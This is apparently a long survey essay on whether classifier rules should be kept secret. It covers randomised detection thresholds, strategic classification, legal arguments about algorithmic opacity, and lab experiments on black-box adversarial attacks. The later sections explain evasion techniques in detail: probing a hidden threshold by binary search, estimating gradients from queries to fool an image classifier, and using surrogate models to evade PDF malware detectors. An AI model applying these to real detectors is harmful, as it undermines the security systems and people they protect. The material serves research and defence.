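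The designer could instead accept a third of the people at 49, two thirds of those at 50, and everybody from 51 upwards. Each extra point then raises the chance of acceptance by at most a third, which is worth no more than the effort of gaining it, so nobody games their score. With 100 people at each score, this rule makes about 67 errors and causes no wasted effort. The cut-off of 52 makes no errors, but the effort it causes is worth 100 acceptances. Braverman and Garg prove that if the aim is accuracy minus the wasted effort of qualified people, then under reasonable assumptions about the effort needed to change a score, there is always a best rule that nobody games. A designer who cares only about accuracy would do better here with the cut-off.

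A lender can make the reward gradual without randomising, by lowering the interest rate as the score rises. But when the decision is yes or no, such as whether to deliver a message, the reward can rise gradually only if the decision is partly random.

### Drawing the threshold at random

Suppose the owner of the detector draws a new threshold for every case, and every value between 0.4 and 0.8 is equally likely. The average threshold is still 0.6. The attacker knows how the owner draws it but not which value comes up. An attack of strength a in this range gets through with probability (0.8 − a)/0.4, so on average it earns

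a × (0.8 − a)/0.4.

| Strength of attack | Return against a fixed 0.6 | Chance of passing the random threshold | Average return against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.375 |
| 0.59 | 0.59 | 52.5% | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 25% | 0.175 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The attacker's best choice is now 0.4. Going higher would earn him more when he gets through, but the extra risk of detection outweighs the gain. The detector still never catches him, but his return drops by a third, from almost 0.6 to 0.4, because he now chooses a weaker attack.

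If the attacker could see each threshold before he attacked, he would go just below it every time and earn 0.6 on average. In the notation of the earlier proof that information cannot hurt, V₀ is 0.4 and V₁ is 0.6, so seeing the threshold first raises his average earnings by 0.2.

A fixed threshold of 0.4 would also hold the attacker to a score of 0.4, but randomising can do this with fewer false alarms. Suppose 1,000 harmless cases score between 0.4 and 0.8, with 400 in the lowest quarter of that range, then 300, 200 and 100, and none above 0.8. A fixed threshold of 0.6 flags 300 of them, a fixed threshold of 0.4 flags all 1,000, and the random threshold flags about 375. Compared with the fixed threshold of 0.6, the random threshold spares about 88 of the 300 flagged cases but flags about 163 of the other 700. A harmless case that scores 0.5, for example, now has a 25% chance of being flagged.

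Randomising the threshold also weakens the defence against attackers who don't adapt. A crude attack of strength 0.7 never got past the fixed threshold, but it gets past the randomised one a quarter of the time.

Randomising the threshold also gives weak false positive attacks a chance of success, but it makes certain success harder. Suppose a competitor wants to get a firm's harmless message blocked by raising its score to the threshold. If he can only raise it to 0.55, he always fails against a fixed threshold of 0.6 but succeeds 37.5% of the time against the random one. To be certain of blocking the message, he now has to raise its score to 0.8 instead of 0.6.

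### The choice of threshold as a game

Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, work out how a defender should choose the probability of using each threshold. Their example is an attacker who guesses passwords on a server and must decide how many to try per second. The defender picks a threshold, and the attacker picks one to stay under. The detector catches the attacker if the defender's threshold is lower than the one he planned for.

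The detector's ROC curve supplies the defender's costs. The background cost of using a threshold t is

(false positive rate at t) × (cost of a false alarm) + (1 − true positive rate at t) × (cost of a missed attack at t).

Part of the defender's loss comes from harmless traffic and attackers who never adapt. The defender loses more whenever an adaptive attacker gets through. The adaptive attacker gains more from a stronger attack if it succeeds, receives a fixed penalty if the detector catches it, and gains and loses nothing if he doesn't attack.

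Lisý and colleagues solve the game in two ways. In a Nash equilibrium, both sides choose without seeing the other's choice, and neither could do better by changing only their own. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender first announces the probability of each threshold. The attacker then picks his best response, still without knowing which threshold will be used.

They computed both for ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system. Across 34 of these curves, the defender's expected loss was 5% to 20% lower than with the best fixed threshold (15% on average) if the defender announced the probabilities. Without the announcement, the reduction was 0.5% to 14% (9% on average). The announcement helps because the attacker then settles for the weakest attack worth considering. If he has to guess the probabilities, he spreads his attacks over several strengths, and some of the stronger ones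 get through. In the two cases they plotted, accounting for an adaptive attacker when choosing the fixed threshold made little difference.

The savings depend on some very strict thresholds. In the paper's illustration, the defender uses the threshold with the lowest background cost 54% of the time, but 13.5% of the time uses one with a false positive rate just below 0.8. That threshold alone adds almost 11 percentage points to the average false positive rate. This may be tolerable if a false alarm only means that somebody glances at a log, but a mail service that blocked four fifths of good mail about a seventh of the time would lose its users. An attacker who can flood the defender with false alarms may also get the defender to drop the strict thresholds.

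The curves were real, but Lisý and colleagues chose the costs, rewards and penalties, and calculated the attacker's behaviour instead of observing it. The percentages therefore show what randomising could save against an attacker who reasons perfectly and has those payoffs.

In the model, a mixture of two thresholds is not equivalent to a single threshold with the same average false positive rate when the attacker adapts, though engineers often treat them as equivalent. The attacker aims just below a single threshold, but against a mixture he aims below one of the two thresholds, and that attack may do a very different amount of damage.

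### Which rules are worth mixing

Lisý and colleagues assume that the defender uses thresholds, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) allows any classifier. With ten possible attacks, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible classifiers, each flagging a different set of attacks. The paper proves that the defender loses nothing by considering only 11 of these classifiers. Each of the 11 flags every attack whose reward to the attacker is above some threshold.

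The proof has three steps:

1. Both sides' payoffs depend only on how often the defender flags each attack, and not on which classifiers do it.
2. In equilibrium, the defender flags a more rewarding attack at least as often as a less rewarding one. (This holds for attacks that look like something a normal user might do. The others need a separate argument.)
3. Mixing thresholds can produce any set of probabilities that rises with the reward. To flag three attacks 20%, 50% and 90% of the time, the defender uses the lowest threshold 20% of the time, the middle one 30% and the highest one 40%, and flags nothing in the remaining 10%.

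The probability of each threshold follows from the attacker's indifference between neighbouring attacks. If the penalty for detection is c and two neighbouring attacks bring rewards of r₁ and r₂, he is indifferent between them when the chance of detection rises by (r₂ − r₁)/c from the smaller to the larger. That increase is the probability of the threshold at r₂. In one numerical example, each extra hit on a target adds 1 to the reward and the penalty for detection is 120, so each threshold inside the range has a probability of 1/120. The attacker responds by imitating only those normal users whose behaviour would be profitable for him.

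A spam filter based on logistic regression ranks messages by how likely they are to be spam. Dritsoula and colleagues find that a defender facing an adaptive attacker should instead rank cases by how much the attacker would gain from them. The two rankings can differ a lot, because some suspicious-looking behaviour benefits an attacker very little.

The paper also calculates what happens when the attacker learns about a feature. In its example, a defender who had counted only visits to a valuable server starts counting failed connections as well. The defender's payoff rose while the attacker didn't know about the second feature, and fell once he found out and adapted. After both sides had adjusted to both features, the defender was still better off than with one feature, but most of the gain was gone. The example has only six possible attacks, but it supports the general claim that knowledge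 helps the attacker, even against a defender who randomises.

The model assumes that the attacker keeps his reward even if the detector catches him, an awkward assumption that the paper discusses. This fits a malicious phone app that has already robbed its users by the time the store removes it, but not spam that never reaches an inbox. It doesn't fit the example with the threshold of 0.6 either.

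Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, drop this assumption and also let the defender be unsure what the attacker wants. The defender picks the most that an attacker may earn on average, G, and flags each case just often enough to enforce it. If an attack earns U when it succeeds and costs the attacker L when the detector catches it, the probability of flagging it is

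(U − G)/(U + L), or zero if U is less than G.

In the running example, U is a and L is zero. With G set to 0.4, the detector flags an attack with probability 1 − 0.4/a, which is 20% at a strength of 0.5, 33% at 0.6 and 60% at full strength. Every attack of strength 0.4 or more gains the attacker exactly 0.4 on average. Among the 1,000 harmless cases above, this rule flags about 247, compared with 375 for the uniform draw and 300 for the fixed threshold of 0.6. No other rule that limits the attacker's average gain to 0.4 flags fewer. However, a full-strength attack now gets through 40% of the time, whereas the uniform draw and the fixed threshold always stop it, so this rule is a poor choice if most attacks come from crude scripts.

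If there are several types of attacker, the defender sets a limit on each type's expected gain and flags cases often enough to meet every limit. Suppose one card thief can resell goods at full price, another gets only half, and the bank wants to hold each thief's expected gain to €100. On a €500 purchase, the bank must flag 80% of the time to hold the first thief to that amount and 60% to hold the second, so it flags 80%.

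Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the method with 284,807 card transactions from September 2013. They replace the recorded frauds with a single imaginary thief who earns the full amount of any purchase that gets through. When blocking a valid purchase costs the bank 0.6% of its value, the rule flags purchases of €700 about 90% of the time. When it costs 7.4%, the rule flags them only about 10% of the time. These rates imply that the thief would earn an average of about €70 per attempt in the first case and about €630 in the second. With randomising, the bank must still trade fraud losses against blocking valid purchases, but the trade-off is better than with a fixed threshold.

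### Retries, probes and unequal treatment

All these results assume that the attacker gets only one try or is penalised for failed ones. If he can resubmit without penalty, needs only one success, and faces a new draw each time, a random threshold can be worse for the defender than a fixed one with the same average. Against the uniform draw between 0.4 and 0.8, an attack of strength 0.65 gets through 37.5% of the time. In six tries, it has a 94% chance of getting through at least once, for an average return of 0.61, which is more than he could get from a fixed threshold of 0.6. With 20 tries, he can raise the strength to 0.73 and the average return to 0.71.

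The owner can prevent this by drawing one threshold per account, or one per day, and keeping it. But then the attacker can find it by binary search. Six queries bring him within 0.01 of it, and his average return goes back to almost 0.6. To keep the benefit of randomising, the owner has to penalise failed attempts, for example by closing the account after a few flags. This works only if new accounts are hard to get.

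An attacker can also average out the randomness by sending repeated queries. If he sends 100 harmless tests that score 0.5 and about 75 pass, he has a good estimate of the chance of passing at that score, and he can do the same at other scores. But the limit of 0.4 already applies to an attacker who knows all these probabilities, so learning them gets him nothing beyond it. He can do better only if he can repeat the attack itself or find out the draw in time to use it.

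Recent papers differ on whether people see the result of the random draw before they respond. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) mainly studies a model where the designer reveals the drawn classifier before people respond. Zuo and Khalili also let applicants respond to the threshold actually drawn. In such models, randomness cannot hide the rule people respond to, though it may still affect accuracy or fairness.

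Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, draw a new classifier for every prediction and keep the draw hidden. They point out that the best randomised rule can never be less accurate than the best fixed rule, because the designer can put all the probability on one classifier. They also claim that it is strictly more accurate if the best fixed rule still makes errors and there are two equally good fixed rules that nobody can game with the same response. Their proof of the second claim assumes that the response that is best for the people being classified also causes the most errors. This is a fair assumption about spammers but not always about applicants, since the qualified people at 50 and 51 in Braverman and Garg's example have to climb to 52 for the decision to be correct.

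Identical applicants may also object to being treated differently. Zuo and Khalili argue that a fixed threshold is also unfair, because it can accept one person and refuse another who is almost the same. They measure this by the largest difference in treatment between any two people, relative to how much their features differ. On simulated credit applicants, a random threshold cut this ratio from 4.42 to 0.10, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On records of law students, the ratio fell from 3.16 to 0.18, but the F1 score dropped from 0.680 to 0.545. A random threshold makes the chance of acceptance more equal, but two people with the same file can still get opposite answers, and it is hard to tell the one who was refused that the system treated both alike.

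Braverman and Garg warn that the law may require identical outcomes for identical applicants. They add that once a gradual rule has persuaded everybody to report their true scores, the designer would make fewer errors by quietly going back to a cut-off of 50, and applicants who expect this will start gaming again. Randomisation is even harder to sustain when several institutions act at once, because each has less reason to keep to the lottery and applicants get more draws. Someone with a one in three chance at each of three colleges has a 70% chance of getting into at least one, if the draws are independent.

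Braverman and Garg therefore suggest adding noise to the information instead of the decision. A regulator could limit what a college sees about its applicants, so that the college applies a fixed cut-off to a noisy score. In some of their examples, this produces more accurate decisions than a fixed cut-off on exact scores. The college also cannot decide to use the exact scores after all, because it never receives them.

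## When disclosure serves the designer or the public

A spam filter's owner wants to stop all spammers, but a lender or examiner wants qualified applicants and candidates to succeed. If knowing the decision rule helps those people too, keeping it secret works against the lender or examiner. Secrecy can also harm the public if an institution uses it to hide bad decisions.

### A pass mark that everyone can see

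*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model of this situation as a game between Jury, who publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who stands for all the people it will classify. Contestant knows the classifier and how much effort or expense it takes to change each feature. People change their features when the decision they want is worth more to them than that effort or expense, and they choose the least demanding change that works. Jury anticipates these changes and tries to classify as many people as possible correctly, where the correct classification depends on the features they started with. The model therefore treats every change as gaming rather than improvement.

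Suppose an exam is scored in whole marks, and people are qualified if they would score at least 60 without cramming. Anyone can add up to 10 marks by memorising old papers, and passing is worth that much effort. If the pass mark is 60, unqualified people at 50 to 59 can cram and pass. Raising it to 70 keeps them out, but qualified people at 60 to 69 then have to cram to pass, as some qualified people do with the cut-off of 52 in Braverman and Garg's example. With one person at each mark, they add 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 marks between them. If nobody crammed, the pass mark could stay at 60 and they would pass without that effort.

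Researchers measure this waste in two ways. Braverman and Garg count the effort that qualified people make. Milli and colleagues count the effort that qualified people would need to make to pass, whether or not they make it, and call this the social burden. At a pass mark of 70, both measures equal 55. At 75, the five people from 60 to 64 can't reach the mark, so they make no effort. The first measure stays at 55, even though five qualified people now fail, while the second rises to 120.

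The higher pass mark works so well here because everybody can add the same number of marks. Suppose instead that two people have each score, one who can add 10 marks and one who can't add any. Every pass mark from 60 to 70 then produces ten errors, and moving it within that range changes only the split between wrong acceptances and wrong refusals. So a designer's loss from publishing a rule depends on how easily different people can change their features, which researchers measured in a field experiment in Kenya.

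Hardt and colleagues prove that a threshold is the best rule if the costs are separable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, under separable costs, at least one of any two people could take on the other's features at no cost. This is plausible for an exam, where anybody can answer badly on purpose, but not for a loan file with dozens of entries. Finding the best rule for general costs is computationally intractable, so *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also considers rules that are only locally optimal.

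### What the designer loses by hiding it

The examiner who chose 70 was counting on people to climb to 70. If he keeps the mark secret, they climb to wherever they think it is. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as the error rate when people respond to their own estimate of a rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the rule itself. In the exam, with one person at each mark, it works out like this:

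| Actual pass mark | What applicants believe | Who passes | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 60 and above | 0 |
| 70 | 68 | 70 and above | 10 |
| 70 | 72 | 62 and above | 2 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 and above | 10 |
| 60 | 58 | 60 and above | 0 |

In the second row, people from 58 to 67 raise their scores to 68 and fail. People at 68 and 69 think they are safe, do nothing, and fail too. The estimate is wrong about only two scores, but ten qualified people lose their place because of it. Small errors have this larger effect because people stop at the lowest score they believe is enough, which puts them in the range where the estimate is wrong. Ghalme and colleagues call the larger group the enlargement set, and prove that the secret rule rejects everyone in it, while the published rule would have accepted them all.

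The last two rows show the opposite case, in which the examiner set the mark for people who don't cram, and the ten people whom secrecy keeps out are unqualified. The price of opacity is negative, which Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge is possible. Their definitions imply that the price must be positive if the enlargement set contains more than twice as many people as the published rule misclassifies. Within that set, secrecy can improve decisions only for people whom the published rule wrongly accepts, and they can't outnumber the published rule's total errors.

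The result is therefore a warning to firms that make a rule stricter to allow for gaming and then hide it, without knowing what people believe the rule to be. If the examiner knew that everyone expected a mark of 68, he could lower the mark to 68 and cut his errors from ten to two, provided the change didn't alter their expectation. But hiding the rule usually leaves him unable to make this calculation.

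People estimate secret rules from what happens to others. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project in which volunteers donated data to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, the country's secret credit score. In their own experiments, on synthetic data and a large set of loan requests, the "price of opacity" (the extra prediction error from keeping the classifier secret) could be quite large. Secrecy disproportionately harmed borrowers with few social connections.

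All of this is consistent with the Blackwell argument that true information cannot hurt someone facing a fixed classifier. For a given pass mark, the applicants in the table do at least as well knowing it as guessing it. With a mark of 70, the applicants who benefit from knowing it are qualified, so the examiner benefits too.

### Telling people part of the truth

A designer can also release a true but incomplete statement, such as "the pass mark is at least 90". Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, model this as naming a set of possible rules that includes the real one. Applicants start with a shared belief about how likely each rule is, drop the ones the statement excludes, and then decide how much to raise their scores.

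In one of their examples, rescaled here to marks out of 100, people's honest scores are spread evenly and those at 95 or above are qualified. The pass mark is 100, and gaining each extra mark takes effort worth 2% of the benefit of passing. If the examiner publishes the pass mark, everyone with an honest score of 50 or more raises it to 100 and passes. He wrongly accepts the 45% of people whose honest scores are between 50 and 95, so his accuracy is 55%.

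Now suppose applicants know only that the pass mark is either 90 or 100, and think 90 is nine times as likely. Someone who starts at 80 raises their score to 90 for what they think is a 90% chance of passing. Going on to 100 would use up 20% of the prize and add only ten percentage points to that chance, so they stop at 90 and fail, because the pass mark is actually 100. Only people who start at 95 or above find it worth going to 100, and accuracy rises to 100%.

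Silence would have worked just as well here, because applicants already believed this. But suppose they instead put the chances at 50% for a mark of 60, 45% for 90 and 5% for 100. The partial statement then works better than either silence or full publication. If the examiner says nothing, raising a score to 100 adds only five percentage points to the chance of passing, so people between 95 and 97.5 don't try, and he wrongly refuses them. If he announces that the mark is at least 90, they do try. Accuracy is 97.5% with silence, 100% with the announcement and 55% with full publication.

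Which policy is best also depends on the error that the designer most wants to avoid. Cohen and colleagues prove, for a single score and costs proportional to distance, that full publication keeps wrongful refusals to a minimum. For wrongful acceptances, silence is never worse than full publication, and in some cases a partial statement beats both. (They call an acceptance "positive", so their false positive is a wrongly accepted applicant.)

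The model assumes that the designer has committed to a rule and knows what applicants believe, and that applicants don't wonder why he has told them only part of what he knows. In the example, anyone who knows that qualified people start at 95 can work out that no sensible examiner would set the mark at 90. They then know the mark is 100, so the partial statement no longer helps the designer. Cohen and colleagues concede that a release may let applicants infer more than the designer intended in this way. Their result also fits the argument about fixed classifiers, since unqualified applicants do best when they know the exact mark and the designer gains by withholding some information about it.

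*Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) considers a lender who keeps the rule secret but advises each applicant what to do. The lender announces in advance how it will choose its advice, so applicants know how far to trust it. The paper shows that with the best such policy, neither side is worse off on average.

Suppose an applicant thinks there is a 50% chance that paying off a debt will get her the loan, and paying it off would cost her 60% of what the loan is worth. If she hears nothing, she doesn't pay. If she knows the rule, she pays only when it helps, which is half the time. Now suppose the lender tells her to pay whenever it would help, and also in two thirds of the cases where it wouldn't. The advice is right 60% of the time, just enough for her to follow it. The lender gains because she now pays off the debt in 83% of cases. On average,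 she is no better off than with silence and worse off than with full disclosure.

### How a published rule can predict better

Publication can even improve a rule's predictions. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) model a firm that hires at a fixed wage and cannot see which applicants are talented, so it looks at two features. The first, such as education, makes people more productive, and talented people acquire it more easily. The second tends to go with talent but adds nothing to productivity, and anyone who knows what it is can fake it with almost no effort. While the algorithm is secret, applicants know that a second feature exists but not what it is.

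When the firm publishes the algorithm, less talented applicants fake the second feature and it stops being informative, which is the usual objection to publishing. Talented applicants can then no longer use that feature to stand out, so they have to invest more in education. If education costs them much less than it costs the others, the others give up and the firm hires only talented people. If the difference is small, both groups invest and the firm hires both. The firm is still better off in that case if education raises productivity enough.

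Suppose the job is worth 10 to any applicant, and a month of training costs a talented person 1 and a less talented person 2. If the firm requires slightly more than five months, it keeps out the less talented applicants, because the training would cost them more than the job is worth. The training costs each talented applicant a little over 5, most of which they might have avoided if the secret feature had identified them. Wang and colleagues find that applicants prefer secrecy in most cases where the firm prefers publication.

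They also find that a firm may have more reason to publish when the secret feature predicts talent well, because such a feature leaves talented people with little reason to train.

The result depends on having a feature that makes people better at the job, and on the firm changing its rule after people respond, until neither side wants to change again. If the firm published its weights and never changed them, less talented applicants would fake the second feature and get in more often, as the argument about a fixed classifier predicts.

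### Four conditions for harmful gaming

Lawyers have asked a related question about real institutions, which often refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that people would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that this is possible in far fewer situations than institutions claim. Most people cannot hack into the data that a classifier uses, so they can influence it only by changing the behaviour that the data record. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, restate four conditions from the earlier article. A disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only if all of them hold:

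1. The rule relies on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the institution really wants to know, and they are loose enough to leave room for gaming.
2. The disclosure is about characteristics that people can change enough to improve their chances.
3. Making the change is worth what it costs them.
4. The change improves how they look to the rule without improving, or better reflecting, how much they deserve the decision.

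If a lender reveals how it uses an applicant's age, the second condition fails, because nobody can change their age. If it reveals that it rewards people for paying off debts, the fourth condition usually fails, because paying off debts is honest improvement. If it reveals that having several credit cards raises the score, all four conditions hold, provided that opening cards is easy and has no effect on repayment.

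Cofone and Strandburg argue that accurate rules are usually hard to game, for the same reason that they are accurate. Their example is a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it requires five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, few people without that devotion will qualify, even if they know the rule. If it requires only a single stint of ten hours, anyone can qualify, but that rule would be a poor guide even if it were secret. They make an exception for accurate rules that depend on something incidental. For example, police may identify gang members very accurately by watching who enters a hideout, but the method stops working once the gang finds out and moves.

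This exception matters more in security than Cofone and Strandburg's article suggests. The words in a spam message are about as incidental as the address of a hideout, because the spammer can change them and still sell the same product. A filter that makes few errors while spammers don't know its weights may make many more once they do. Cofone and Strandburg's presumption that accurate rules are safe to disclose is more convincing for jobs and loans, where the features often have some causal connection with the outcome.

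They also expect complex rules to be harder to game, since people can't tell which combination of changes will help. That is reasonable for a loan applicant who applies once, but complexity gives less protection against an attacker with software and thousands of queries, as Lowd and Meek's experiments on spam filters showed.

### Secrecy as a shield for the institution

In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg turn from the people who might game a rule to the institutions that run it. They treat these institutions as agents who make decisions for the public but may have interests of their own. An institution may save money by using a crude rule, or avoid embarrassment by hiding a biased one. If it discloses nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it fears gaming or criticism. Strandburg told NYU Law's *Inner Workings* that she and Cofone had felt the gaming argument "was being used as an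 excuse" to avoid debating trade secrecy and explainability.

New York City's school admissions depend partly on priority rules and partly on random numbers. Officials have defended secrecy by citing trade secrets and the risk that parents would game the process. Parents can't change their random number, though they might list different schools if they knew it. Officials would still have to explain why that is harmful.

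Cofone and Strandburg show that institutions have a motive to exaggerate the risk of gaming, but not how often they do so. They propose a way to test claims about gaming using the rule's errors.

If a rule makes many errors of both kinds, they see little point in keeping it secret, because someone who changes their behaviour to get approved is about as likely to be correcting an error as creating one. If it makes very few errors, they presume that it is hard to game. Cases in between are harder to judge, but the balance between the two errors can help. An institution's claim that disclosure would lead to undeserved approvals is more plausible if it mostly errs by rejecting deserving people than if it already approves many undeserving people and has done little about it.

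### What to disclose, and to whom

Cofone and Strandburg also want disclosure to start with error rates, along with the share of each group that gets each decision. These figures can reveal a lot without disclosing any of the classifier's weights. A rule that is wrong for 10% of people overall could be wrong for 3% of one group and 35% of another, if the first group makes up about 78% of the people. Cofone and Strandburg cite COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its overall error rates were similar for black and white defendants, but it was more likely to wrongly predict that black defendants would reoffend.

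They claim that publishing error rates creates no legitimate worry about gaming, which is nearly right. A fraudster who learns that a system misses 30% of false claims still doesn't know how to write one that gets through. But he can work out that a false claim is worth trying if the gain is more than about 2.3 times the penalty, so the figure could affect whether he tries.

An institution that can't explain a suspicious pattern of errors would then have to disclose more. If it doesn't know its error rates, Cofone and Strandburg think it has already failed a minimum standard, and regulators might ban the rule until it finds out. Later disclosures could go to different audiences:

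| Audience | What it could see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Error rates, outcomes by group, the rule's purpose, sources of its data | May lack the expertise to use technical details |
| People the rule will judge | Features they can't change, or can improve only by becoming more deserving | Some features allow both gaming and improvement |
| Auditors or an expert agency | Weights, threshold and code, in confidence | Whoever pays or appoints them may influence them |
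| Experts in a court case | Material relevant to the case, under a protective order | Other people learn little from it |

These audiences overlap, since an applicant is also a member of the public and a competitor might apply for a loan. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore give everyone only the details that can't be gamed and show the rest to trusted intermediaries. They concede that intermediaries bring back the original problem, because auditors and agencies have interests of their own.

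### The case for keeping some rules secret

The strongest candidates for secrecy are rules that look for people who are hiding something. Kroll and colleagues, quoted by Cofone and Strandburg, argue that the rules for choosing which tax returns to audit or which passengers to search may have to be partly secret. In 2006 the legal scholar William Stuntz made a stronger claim about terrorists: "Whatever information they have, they will use." Reddit published most of its code but kept secret the part that obscures vote counts, to stop automated accounts from manipulating its rankings.

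Suppose a tax agency audits everyone who claims to have given more than 5% of their income to charity. If the limit becomes known, a cheat claims 4.9%. All four of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions hold here. The agency can't solve the problem by making the limit stricter, as the examiner did. If it lowers the limit to 4%, the cheat claims 3.9%, and the agency audits people who honestly gave 4.5%. Qualified people could meet the exam's higher mark by improving their scores, but these honest taxpayers can avoid an audit only by claiming less than they gave.

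The models of hiring and exams are of little use to an agency looking for fraud. In those models, disclosure helps the designer when it lets qualified people distinguish themselves. If only dishonest people respond to the rule, disclosure helps only them. Cofone and Strandburg accept in their 2026 article that a secret, gameable rule is sometimes the best option, when a better one would be too difficult or expensive. But the reason for hiding the 5% limit does not justify hiding the agency's error rates, or hiding the limit from an auditor.

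Disclosure can also backfire outside crime. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* cites evidence from 2003 that public report cards for American hospitals led them to avoid sick patients and seek out healthy ones, and that patients were worse off as a result. The hospitals knew more about their patients than the analysts grading the hospitals did, so they could choose patients who would improve their scores. However, the report cards both made the scoring more transparent and gave hospitals a new reason to care about their scores, so this evidence can't separate the effect of being graded in public from the effect of knowing how the grades work.

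### What cryptography does and does not teach

People who oppose secrecy often appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key, the short secret that each pair of users shares. Hardt and colleagues give a similar warning about classifiers, which Ghalme and colleagues quote: "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem." Their reasons are that information may leak and that outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions.

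The warning is sound, but a classifier has no real equivalent of a key. Users can replace a leaked key in a fraction of a second by generating another at random, and the old key doesn't help an attacker guess the new one. The owner of a leaked model has to train and test a replacement, perhaps after collecting new data. If the replacement is trained on similar examples, it will probably give similar weights to the same features, so what an attacker learned from the old model would help in attacking the new one.

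Keys are also much harder to find by trial and error. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and in a good cipher a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. In the toy spam filter, four scores were enough to reveal every weight.

A hidden random threshold is closer to a cryptographic key, since the owner can publish the method for drawing it and freely draw a new one. But it gives much weaker protection, because it only lowers an attacker's expected gain, while a good cipher leaves someone without the key almost no chance of breaking it.

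The principle is most useful as advice about testing. An owner who tests a classifier only against attackers who know nothing about it will not find out what happens when the model leaks. The tests should include attackers who know the features, weights and threshold. The owner can run these tests without publishing any of that information. A tax agency could give outside experts full details of its model in confidence, let them attack it, and publish how often they succeeded.

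## Laboratory attacks in which the attacker's knowledge is varied

Researchers can measure how much each piece of information helps an attacker by attacking the same classifier repeatedly and changing what the attacker knows. Most of the experiments below date from 2013 to 2020. Their query counts depend on the attacks used at the time, and a better attack on the same classifier would need fewer queries.

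### One image classifier, three kinds of feedback

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked InceptionV3, a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes with 78% accuracy. For each photograph, they picked a wrong class at random and tried to make the network choose it. They changed no pixel value by more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.

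| What the attacker sees | Images attacked | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score of every class | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The name of the top class | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries by more than 200 but hardly changed how often the attack worked. The last row covers only 100 images, so the difference between 90% and 93.6% could be chance. Ilyas and colleagues mention an image-filtering service that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the three median query counts would cost about $22, $113 and $6,500.

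All three attacks rely on the gradient, a list of how fast the target class's score rises as each pixel value increases. An attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient from the network's weights, but one with score access has to estimate it. The obvious way is to raise and lower each value in turn and record the score. A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 values, so a single gradient would take 536,406 queries, and the attack needs a new gradient at every step.

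Ilyas and colleagues instead change all the values at once in random directions. They draw a list u of random numbers, one for each pixel value, and query the image x twice, once with a small multiple of u added and once with it subtracted. If the score is higher with u added, then u points roughly uphill. With m such lists, the estimate is

g = 1/(2mσ) × sum over i of [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] × uᵢ,

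where P is the score of the target class and σ is the size of the change, here 0.001.

Suppose an image had only two values, and the score rose by 3 for each unit of the first and by 1 for each unit of the second. Along the direction (1, −1) the score rises at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2, which contributes 2 × (1, −1) = (2, −2). Along (1, 1) it rises at a rate of 4, which contributes (4, 4). The average of the two contributions is (3, 1), the true gradient.

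With 268,203 values and only 50 queries, each estimate is very rough, but the attacker only has to move roughly uphill. He moves every value a small fixed amount in its estimated direction, pulls back any value that has passed the 0.05 limit, and estimates again. The median attack with full scores took about 230 of these steps.

An attacker who sees only the top class can't see the score of his target class at first, because that class isn't on top. If he wants the network to call a picture of skiers a dog, he therefore starts with a photograph of a dog and blends in as much of the skiers as he can while "dog" stays on top. He then uses the estimated gradient to raise the dog score, which lets him blend in more.

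An attacker who sees only labels also needs a substitute for the score. Ilyas and colleagues make 50 copies of the image, add different random noise to each, and count how many the network still labels as a dog. If 45 copies keep the label, the image is probably further from the decision boundary than if only 30 do. The count is informative only near the boundary, since far from it every copy gets the same label. Each substitute score takes 50 queries instead of one, which explains most of the 54-fold rise in queries between the last two rows of the table.

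### Attacking a copy instead

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by developing the attack on a surrogate model. The attack transfers if it also works on the real target. This can happen because models trained on similar examples tend to learn similar rules. For example, any filter trained on a lot of spam will probably give "free" a positive weight. But two such filters may differ in exactly where the boundary lies and in how they classify messages unlike any in their training data.

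*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) varied what the attacker knew about detectors of malicious PDF files. Each detector counted about 100 keywords in a file's internal structure. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file but couldn't remove any, because removing an object can corrupt the file. In one scenario, the attacker had the trained detector. In the other, he knew the features and the type of model, but not the weights or the training data. He trained a surrogate on 100 files, using the labels the target detector gave them, while the target was trained on 500.

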